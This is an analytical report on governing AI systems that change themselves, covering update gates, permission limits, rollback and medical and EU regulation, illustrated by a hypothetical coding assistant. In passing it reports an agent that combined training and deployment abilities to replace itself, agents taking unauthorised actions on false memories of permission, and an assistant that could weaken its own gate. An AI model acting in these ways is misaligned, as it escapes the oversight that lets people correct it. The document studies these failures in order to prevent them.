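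## Restricting what the system may change and do, and preparing to reverse it

A ceiling test covers only the abilities that testers thought to look for, but some limits work without measuring ability. If the coding assistant's credential gives access only to test servers, the database script cannot delete a customer's records, even if no one has tested it. Such a limit holds only while the assistant cannot bypass the software that enforces it.

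*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* groups these limits under four controls. Modification boundaries set what a system may change and who may widen that scope. The other three are pre-commit gating, independent verification and authorisation, and traceability and recovery. These largely match the four conditions of governed change, but add that whoever proposes an update should not also approve it. The paper is a survey with no experiment of its own, so it does not establish how well the controls work.

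### Which parts may change

How freely a system may change a part of itself should depend on how easily people can see and undo the change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent into five layers and scores each from 0 to 1 for how often it changes (*μ*), how strongly it affects later behaviour (*c*), how easily people can reverse a change (*r*) and how easily they can observe one (*o*). The difficulty of governing a layer is then

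*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*)/(*o* + 0.05)

| Layer | *μ* | *c* | *r* | *o* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in safe and helpful behaviour | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| The agent's written description of itself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes after deployment | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

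These scores are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements. Under the formula, the self-description is the easiest layer to govern even though it changes most often, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. Better records can make other layers easier to govern too. If logging raised the observability of memory from 0.55 to 0.95, the difficulty of governing it would fall from 0.61 to 0.36.

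The software firm could draw its boundaries as follows.

| Part | Who may propose a change | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Project notes | The assistant | The project's developer |
| Skills | The assistant | The engineer responsible for the systems the skill uses |
| Tools and packages | The assistant or a developer | The security team |
| Harness | Engineers | A second engineer |
| Weights | The retraining job | The release manager |
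| Permissions | Engineers | The owner of the database or server |
| Update gate, tests and logs | The security team | A manager outside the assistant's team |

Boundaries also have to cover combinations of permitted actions. In Irregular's study, an agent that could both train and deploy a model combined these abilities to replace itself. The firm's retraining job should therefore be able to save a new checkpoint but not deploy it.

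Keeping some parts fixed also makes faults easier to trace. *Governed Capability Evolution* keeps the robot's planner fixed and changes only its skills, because engineers would struggle to find the cause of a fault or decide what to restore if both changed at once. The firm loses some of this advantage when it tests a week's skills and a new checkpoint as one bundle.

### A new skill brings no new authority

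*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends that new capabilities not confer authority. That rule would not have saved the customer's records, because the assistant already had access to the live database and the database script only used that access in a new way. The firm also needs to follow the paper's advice to give a system only the permissions it needs, for a limited time.

Let *U* be the set of permissions the developer holds, *T* the set the task needs and *D* the set a skill declares. While the skill runs, the session gets only the permissions that appear in all three:

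*U* ∩ *T* ∩ *D*

Adding a set to this intersection can only remove permissions, so no skill or combination of skills can widen the session's authority. Suppose the developer may write to test servers and live databases, and the task is to repair a failing test, which needs only the test servers. A script that declares a need for both still gets access only to the test servers, and any attempt it makes to connect to a live database fails.

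The formula works only if something other than the assistant determines *T*. The harness could take *T* from a fixed list of task types and ask the developer about anything unusual. The formula can also fail if the customer's configuration file contains a live password, because any skill that copies the file also copies the authority that password grants, and the intersection no longer describes what the session can do. A separate service, outside the assistant's reach, should hold the live passwords and issue short-lived credentials.

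An agent can also mistake a memory for permission. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", which is permission for the stored item to influence a later decision. An agent may save a note that a customer allowed a database reset in May, but that note should not count as approval for a reset in June. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cites EAL-Bench, a benchmark in which false memories of permission led agents to take unauthorised actions.

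### Separating proposer, tester and approver

An assistant that wrote, tested and approved its own skills could make the same mistake at all three steps. At the firm's gate, therefore, separate software tests each skill and an engineer approves it.

This helps more when the tester and the approver make different mistakes. Suppose 8 of each week's 400 candidate skills are harmful, and the tester and the approver each miss 10 per cent of harmful skills. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of the harmful skills get through, or about 4 a year. If the approver just reads the test report and agrees with it, 10 per cent do, or about 42 a year.

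A second AI model may not be an independent tester, because it may share the assistant's blind spots. Loading both from the same weights makes this worse, because the weekly retraining then changes the tester too. The firm should keep the testing model fixed and load it from a separate file.

The gate's records can show whether its selection favours risky updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* proposes comparing the average risk of the accepted candidates with that of all the proposals. Suppose one proposal takes harmful actions in 10 per cent of tests and another in 30 per cent, for an average of 20 per cent. If the gate always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, the accepted risk is 10 percentage points above that average. The firm can calculate this only if it keeps the rejected candidates and tests them the same way as the accepted ones.

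### Staging an update

*Governed Capability Evolution* describes a staged gate for new versions of a robot's skills and tests it in simulation. A new version first enters a registry, where the robot's planner cannot call it. Software then runs four compatibility checks on it.

| Check | What it establishes | How the coding assistant could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The current system can still call the new version | A script needs a setting that existing callers do not supply |
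| Policy | Existing rules cover what the new version may do | A script needs write access to a server that no rule mentions |
| Behaviour | Errors, retries and timing have not become worse | A script retries failed commands far more often |
| Recovery | The system can stop the new version and go back | A script deletes the data that the old version needs |

The gate rejects a version that fails the interface check. If a version fails the policy check, the gate rejects it or sends it for human review. A version that fails the behaviour check may run only in trials. If recovery is doubtful, the gate may require more trials or human review, or activate the version only with rollback ready.

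In the remaining stages, the new version first runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where testers add noise, delays and tool failures. It then enters shadow deployment, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version, but only the old version controls the robot. Monitoring continues after activation, and the system restores the old version if the new one misbehaves.

Shadow deployment is harder for a coding assistant. The firm could record the commands the new version proposes without running them, but the second command usually depends on the result of the first. Each shadow session therefore needs its own copy of the code and databases, where it can run commands.

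The researchers use a hypothetical example to show why checks on individual actions are not enough. An updated grasping skill uses 40 per cent more force and skips an optional alignment check. Every grasp stays within the force limit, so each one passes a permission check. But anomalies rise from 5 to 18 per cent of runs, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped check. Only comparing the two versions before activation reveals either problem.

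### A robot arm under three upgrade policies

To test the gate, the researchers simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of these three skills, they prepared 6 good updates and 8 faulty ones, 42 in all. The faulty updates changed an interface, requested broader permissions, behaved less safely or made recovery harder.

The compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty updates and passed all 18 good ones. The other six faulty updates were borderline. One kind raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, just below the 5-point threshold, and the researchers report that later stages caught such cases. Of the problems found during trials, the sandbox revealed 60 per cent and shadow deployment the rest. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retries, which appeared only with live timing.

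The main experiment compared three settings. In the static setting the robot kept its original skills. In the unrestricted setting each new version replaced the old one immediately, and in the governed setting it had to pass the gate. The figures below are averages for the last of six rounds, over 15 runs. (The description of the method mentions five runs and eight rounds, which doesn't match the results.)

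| Setting | Task success | Unsafe activations | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Unrestricted upgrade | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Governed upgrade | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

An activation counts as unsafe if the new version goes on to act unsafely. The safety gains over unrestricted upgrade are statistically significant (*p* = 0.003 for unsafe activations and 0.016 for policy violations). However, finding no unsafe activations in only 15 runs is still consistent with up to an 18 per cent chance that any given run would have at least one.

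The table does not support the researchers' conclusion that the gate keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Unrestricted upgrade gained 7.4 points over the static robot, while governed upgrade gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. Given the variation between runs, the 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. The 5.5-point gap between the governed and unrestricted settings isn't statistically significant either (*p* = 0.094), so how much improvement the gate prevents remains uncertain.

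In a separate test, the researchers upgraded the robot and then disturbed its operation with sensor noise, slower motors or a different mix of objects. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6 per cent of 240 attempts, and success rates for the three disturbances ranged from 78.3 to 81.7 per cent.

In simulation, the researchers could plant the faults, so they knew which updates the gate should stop, and they could repeat the experiment without breaking a robot. But they designed the faults around the four checks, which probably made them easier to catch than faults that arise naturally. More than half of the candidate updates were faulty, so the experiment cannot show how often a real robot's updates would be faulty. Rollback would probably fail more often on real hardware, because the simulator can restore an earlier physical state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something heavy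 or touching a person.

### Protecting the gate

A harmful change to the gate is more serious than a harmful skill because it affects every later update, not only the tasks that load one skill. In the example with 8 harmful candidates a week, an independent tester and approver let through about 4 a year. If an update made the gate accept everything, all 416 harmful candidates in a year would get through, and the error budget would no longer guarantee anything.

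The assistant could change the gate without attacking it. If a developer asked it to speed up a slow test suite, it might remove the slowest checks. It might also update a shared library that the gate uses, or "correct" a test that an approved skill keeps failing. The gate therefore needs protection from ordinary maintenance as well as from deliberate attempts by the system to escape control.

A second gate could check changes to the first, but then something has to protect the second, and so on. There are three ways to end this regress.

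The firm could make the gate unchangeable by putting it on read-only storage and letting nobody edit it. This ends the regress because the last check never changes. But if the tests miss a kind of harm, they will miss it every week, and they will become less relevant as the assistant's work changes. Permanent rules suit simple limits that should hold for years, such as a ban on deleting live databases without a person's approval.

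**Enforcing the limit from outside.** The firm can let people, but not the assistant, change the gate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* requires that approval stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Under *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, a system may likewise revise its internal critics, which help it find mistakes, but not the final assessment of whether an update succeeded. For robots, the paper recommends that the system also be unable to change emergency stops or limits on force and speed.

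The regress ends here with people, who can be tired, rushed or wrong, and who may depend on the system they are supposed to control. If the firm's security engineers use the coding assistant to maintain the gate, the assistant is writing its own controls. They should maintain the gate by hand or with a different tool. Protecting an assessment also does not prevent reward hacking.

**Developers can require every edit to preserve the limit.** The system may then edit anything, including the gate, as long as each edit also preserves the rule that protects the limit. If the first version meets the limit and every edit preserves it, then by induction every later version meets it too. This option allows the most improvement but depends most on the check, because once an edit breaks the limit, nothing in the system is left to restore it. If each edit has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the limit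 unnoticed, the limit has a 95 per cent chance of surviving 52 edits but only a 59 per cent chance of surviving 520.

The check can be exact for a limit such as "the assistant's list of permissions never grows", because software only has to confirm that every permission on the new list was also on the old one. No such comparison can establish that the assistant will never delete a customer's record.

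Edits that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Suppose one edit moves the script's address check into a shared library, and another removes a library function that seemed unused when the assistant proposed the edit. Each edit leaves the check in place when tested alone, but merging them removes it, so the gate has to examine the merged version. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists as an open problem which safety properties can survive a long series of different updates.

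For the coding assistant, outside enforcement seems the best default, because the firm can correct the gate when it finds a mistake. The firm can also add a few permanent rules and compare permission lists exactly. It cannot yet rely on a general rule that every edit must preserve safety.

The prototype in *Governed Capability Evolution* also keeps its gate separate from the skills that change. The paper still lists five ways the gate could fail without tampering: incomplete checks, differences between tests and real use, wrong settings, gaps in monitoring, and a rollback that is unavailable when needed.

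### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback can fail even inside the software if the operator restores only part of the system. Tallam tested this with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one calling for quick, decisive answers, let the agent save memories of users asking for speed, and then restored the original description but kept the memories.

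A second model rated the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the decisive style scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the partial rollback. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment was small and did not test an agent that saved the same requests under its original description, so the users' requests alone might have produced the effect. In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam used 50 neutral technical questions and answers as the memories, and measured how much the agents' answers differed in meaning from their original ones. On average, 78 and 80 per cent of the difference remained after the partial rollback. Tallam cautions that adding any text to the context might have a similar effect.

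A complete rollback would have worked in both experiments. The weights never changed, so restoring the description and clearing the memory would have given each model exactly its original input. The firm can roll back its notes, skills and harness in the same way if it keeps old versions of all three and restores them together.

Weights are harder to restore. Suppose the firm finds the fault in the database script six weeks after the first contaminated retraining. It can go back to the checkpoint from before that retraining and retrain without the sessions that loaded the script. But every session in those six weeks came from a model that may already have had the habit, even if the session never loaded the script. To be safe, the firm would have to leave out all of these sessions or check them for the habit.

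The problem spreads further when the assistant derives new skills from an affected one. It might have adapted the script to rebuild caches, then adapted that version to reset message queues. If the number of affected skills grows by 50% each week, one skill becomes about 11 after six weeks (1.5⁶ = 11.4), and deleting the original still leaves about ten.

To find them, the firm needs a record of which skills, sessions and checkpoints each update came from. It can then suspend everything downstream of the script and test each item before restoring it. The record shows only where the fault could have spread, so untested items need a different label from those that passed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the bad influence could become active again. The survey finds little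 evidence so far on repairing derived items or on whether faults return when learning resumes.

The firm can rehearse a repair. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* suggests adding a known fault to a saved copy of the system, letting the copy learn from it, and then removing the fault. Testers measure which effects remain, make the repair, turn learning back on and test again later. The rehearsal could reveal missing records before the firm needs them.

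Restoring the previous version can also create problems. It may not work with a database that engineers have since changed, or may contain a security flaw that the new version fixed. The firm should test from time to time whether the old version still runs, and check its permissions against the current rules before restoring it.

Rolling back the software does not reverse what the system has already done in the world. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* gives as examples an injury caused by a robot and a patient who missed the time for treatment. A company may also have to investigate unauthorised actions, correct records and compensate people. Limits on such actions have to be in place before the system can take them.

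The firm can make some actions reversible by design. For example, a delete command could move tables to a protected store for 30 days before erasing them. It can also limit the rate of harm:

largest loss = highest permitted rate × time until someone stops it

If a credential can delete at most 100 records an hour and monitoring stops the fault within four hours, the loss is at most 400 records. But if 200 developers' assistants each have one, the total could reach 80,000, so the limit has to apply to their combined deletions.

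### The price of control, and whether it would last

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the trials before activation took only 2 to 5 seconds per update in the detailed physics simulation, so 400 updates would take up to about half an hour. Tests of a coding assistant take much longer, and people's time costs more than the computing time for either.

Delay matters less when updates can be reviewed in parallel. Suppose the assistant gains 0.8 points a week and each update needs two weeks of review. If a new update enters review every week, the assistant stays 1.6 points behind where it would otherwise be, and the gap does not grow. If work on each update can't start until the last one is approved, the firm completes one update every three weeks, and the assistant gains about 14 points a year instead of 42. Starting the next update early avoids this wait but risks wasted work, since rejecting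 one update may also invalidate those built on it.

A gate that wrongly rejects half of the good updates loses about 21 of the 42 points every year. Another experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* suggests that a gate could reject that many. It compared three sets of rules, and the gate stopped every faulty update under all of them. But the reported "false-accept rate" was 54 per cent under the loosest rules and 64 per cent under the strictest, and a gate that stops every faulty update can't have a high false-accept rate. The figures are probably false-rejection rates, because the researchers explain them by saying that stricter rules turn away some good updates. If so, the gate rejected more than half of the good updates, although the earlier screening test had accepted all of them.

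A rival that skips review can avoid these losses, and competition may then push the firm to weaken its controls. This is a serious objection. In the robot experiment, a customer comparing task success would have preferred the unrestricted robot, at 72.9 per cent, to the governed one, at 67.4 per cent, and would not have seen the unsafe activations. Customers have little reason to pay for a slower product when the harm it prevents would appear later or fall on someone else.

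The pressure would affect some controls more than others. Keeping records, storing the tests separately and restricting access to live databases reduce measured performance only slightly. Human review and strict thresholds are more likely to be relaxed because they delay updates that look useful. They would probably weaken gradually. Cutting review from 30 minutes to 5 per skill would reduce the firm's weekly review time from 200 hours to about 33, and each shortened review might look reasonable by itself.

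The firm can make this erosion visible by treating a shorter review or a looser threshold as a change to the gate. Someone whose targets do not depend on release speed should decide whether to approve each change and record the reason. This gives the firm a chance to refuse, but it does not stop rivals from prioritizing speed.

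## Getting a changing system approved

If competition tempts a firm to relax its own controls, it helps if someone outside the firm must agree first. But an outside authority usually approves one version of a system, and a changing system soon differs from it. Medical regulators have the most developed solution, which is to approve a product together with a plan for changing it.

### Predetermined change control plans

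The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to change its device later. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission.

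The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not legally binding. A change control plan has three parts.

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether all devices will change alike or each will adapt to its own hospital.
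- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the criteria for acceptance in advance and keeps test data apart from training data. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

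The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against bio-creep. A manufacturer also generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself, so it can't loosen its criteria for accepting updates without the FDA's approval. In December 2020 the agency began a project on *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols* with Jean Feng, who had simulated bio-creep.

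According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), if the plan lists a change and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the protocol describes, the manufacturer only has to document the change. Otherwise, the manufacturer will usually need to make a new submission. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan covers reducing false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one couldn't do, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses. That requires a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

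In that example, the regulator learns of the ability because the manufacturer wants to advertise it. A coding assistant can use a new ability whether or not anyone advertises it, so a plan for such an assistant would have to include tests for abilities that nobody has claimed.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who work for Imvaria, describes an update made under Fibresolve's plan. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, the system uses version 1.

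They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 and version 1 found 34. Specificity among the other 217 rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the protocol only required version 2 to meet the original device's minimums (sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80) and be no more than 10 points worse than version 1. The estimated change in sensitivity was +3.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so it passed.

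The margin is wide for a device that starts at 41 per cent sensitivity. A version with a true sensitivity of 32 per cent would fall within it, although that version would probably have failed a test of this size. The minimums stop a long series of updates from taking sensitivity much lower. Both rules set lower limits, which makes sense for a diagnostic device because the main danger is that it gets worse, but the plan sets no upper limit.

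Testing version 2 on the original patients also repeated a weakness of the first test. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, and the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* warned that the results might not hold for newer equipment. Results on the old scans cannot show whether version 2 works on newer equipment, which makes data collected after release more important.

The accounts differ on when the FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say this happened in the device's original authorisation, but the FDA (2025) lists a separate clearance, "Fibresolve (with PCCP)". The FDA received that submission on 30 June 2025 and made its decision 130 days later, on 7 November.

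### Devices that update themselves

Fibresolve went from one fixed version to another. No device that continuously updates itself appears to have won authorisation. Healthcare Dive, covering the FDA's first final guidance in December 2024, described the AI devices then on the market as locked. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, counts more than 1,500 authorised AI devices by June 2026 and says that those on the market are still generally locked.

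In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of changes the software may make. But *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan of any kind.

China's regulator is stricter and doesn't allow medical devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data needs a new review if the model's performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last version the regulator registered.

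If a review is required only when a gain in accuracy is statistically significant, the result depends on the number of test cases. Suppose a manufacturer tests each version on 200 separate cases and accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the gain isn't significant. With 20,000 cases per version, even a 1-point gain would be significant. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a review by testing less, unless the regulator also sets a minimum number of cases.

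### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea of planned change beyond medicine. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to safety components of some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Four provisions cover what happens afterwards.

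- **Article 3(23)** defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
- **Article 43(4)** requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
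- **Article 15(4)** requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan, so that they can check whether it still complies.

The exemption in Article 43(4) resembles an FDA plan, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products the provider does the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the list of permitted changes. The Act also doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe future performance. Accepting "the system will improve with use" would make the exemption almost unlimited, but requiring a forecast of exact scores would make it useless for a system that learns.

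A gain in capability isn't by itself a substantial modification. Article 43(4) requires no new assessment if an unplanned update makes a system much more capable but doesn't change its purpose or affect its compliance. A dangerous gain could well affect compliance, since the requirements cover risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, but the provider has to notice the gain to know that a new assessment is needed.

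These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, the EU's separate rules for medical devices already require a new assessment after any significant change to an algorithm, but have no explicit provision for software that learns in use.

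### When developers must look again

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Developers of the most powerful ones can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's most serious risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

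The Code's unusually broad examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power for each answer, new ways of building the model into other systems, and serious incidents. Better test methods also count, so a report can need updating even if the model hasn't changed. Before releasing a deliberate change, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and update the report. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

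These rules fit drift less well, where a model changes without a deliberate decision. The developer then has a reasonable time to update the report after it learns of grounds for an update. One exception to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A developer can only know that by testing, so one that tests little could claim the exception in good faith for a model that has drifted. The Code does ask for lighter evaluations between full ones, at trigger points such as a date or an amount of computing power.

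Developers also have their own safety frameworks. The early versions set numerical thresholds for when to evaluate a model. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Later versions rely more on judgement.

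| Framework | What leads to another assessment | Kind of trigger | Memory, tools and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A risk report is due every three to six months, or a new model is significantly more capable | Time and judged capability | The next scheduled report can include them |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new agent substantially advances the frontier, deployment conditions change significantly, or an update brings unexpectedly large gains | Judged capability and kind of release | Significant new features can count |
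| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Judged capability | They count most clearly when they come with a new version of the model |

Scheduled assessments work better for a system that changes gradually, because they happen even if nobody has noticed a gain. Starting an assessment when developers judge that capability has grown substantially is better for sudden jumps, but it is circular, because developers need some evidence of a large gain before they start the assessment that would measure it. None of the three frameworks sets a numerical limit on cumulative change from an approved baseline.

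Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a developer has kept such commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. They found vague thresholds, phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions, and some commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score describes an older version. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that.

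American states have begun to give these frameworks legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so the law applies to changes after release but largely lets each large developer choose the threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

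New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawmakers have amended it to follow California's law closely. Both laws use thresholds based on the amount of computing power used in training. Saved skills, notes and permissions can make a system more capable without adding to that amount. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues more generally that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities in use, and that there could eventually be at least as many different models as users.

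### The weekly retraining under these rules

Suppose the software firm built its coding assistant on an open model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, and each weekly retraining uses 10²⁰. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that when a company modifies someone else's general-purpose model, it should be treated as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even if the firm had to add up all its updates, it would take about 3,300 weeks, or 64 years, to reach that threshold.

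| Rule | Does it reach the weekly retraining? | What could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Only if the assistant were part of a medical device | Skills that nobody could describe in advance |
| EU high-risk rules | Only for a high-risk use, such as judging employees' performance | Gains that leave purpose and compliance unchanged |
| Code of Practice | No, unless the firm becomes the provider of a model powerful enough for these rules | Changes that the firm makes to someone else's model |
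| Developers' frameworks | No, because the firm is not the original developer | The same |
| California and New York | No, because the training is far below 10²⁶ operations | Smaller models, and all growth outside the weights |

None of these rules would have required anyone outside the firm to examine the script that deleted the customer's records. The firm could still use the FDA's method and have its largest customers, or an auditor they trust, approve a plan. The weekly retraining suits such a plan fairly well, because the firm can describe the data, the training method and the expected gain, then commit to fresh tests against both the March baseline and last week's checkpoint. The firm would have to add a ceiling test for dangerous abilities, which the FDA's version lacks.

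The 400 skills a week are harder to get approved, because the firm can't list in advance what the assistant will write. It could instead describe a class of permitted skills, such as scripts under a certain length that run only on test servers and cannot reach the network. A skill outside the class would need separate approval. This approach is close to the FDA's suggestion of boundaries for automatic updates, and an auditor can check the boundary without predicting every skill. The impact assessment would still have to cover combinations of skills and each developer's separate notes.

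If something goes wrong anyway, it may be unclear who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose ordinary use gradually makes the model discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect it. In the firm's case, the original developer, the firm and the engineer who asked for a test repair have similar roles. A plan could at least name who must test each kind of change. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, but warns that such monitoring could seriously intrude on users' privacy.

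### Delayed corrections

The strongest practical argument against stricter approval is that faulty systems stay in use while their corrections wait for approval. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* says that reapplying after a significant improvement takes a long time and hinders timely correction. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* warns that, without well-designed change plans, reviews could delay improvements that would help patients.

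Delaying approval does the most damage when the update is a repair. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day and a flaw destroys data in one session out of 1,000. If engineers write and test a fix in one day but then wait 130 days for approval, the length of Fibresolve's review, the flaw would destroy data in about 130 more sessions.

Strict rules can also encourage companies to freeze a product that would be safer if they updated it. The low use of FDA plans might mean that even planned change is too burdensome, but Eglovitch reports that the researchers who counted the plans had not identified the barriers to using them. Many manufacturers may have had no changes planned.

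The objection only partly applies to existing rules. Under the FDA's separate guidance on software changes, a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. The Code of Practice requires a new model report only when there is reason to think the old explanation of the risks no longer holds, and a narrow repair should rarely give such a reason.

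A plan for the coding assistant could also approve some responses in advance. Engineers could immediately remove a skill, withdraw a permission or take the assistant offline, because none of these gives it new authority. They could release an urgent security patch after a short test, provided they run the full tests within two weeks and the patch expires if it fails. The auditor would have to check what each patch changes, since a firm in a hurry could otherwise label an ordinary upgrade as a security fix.
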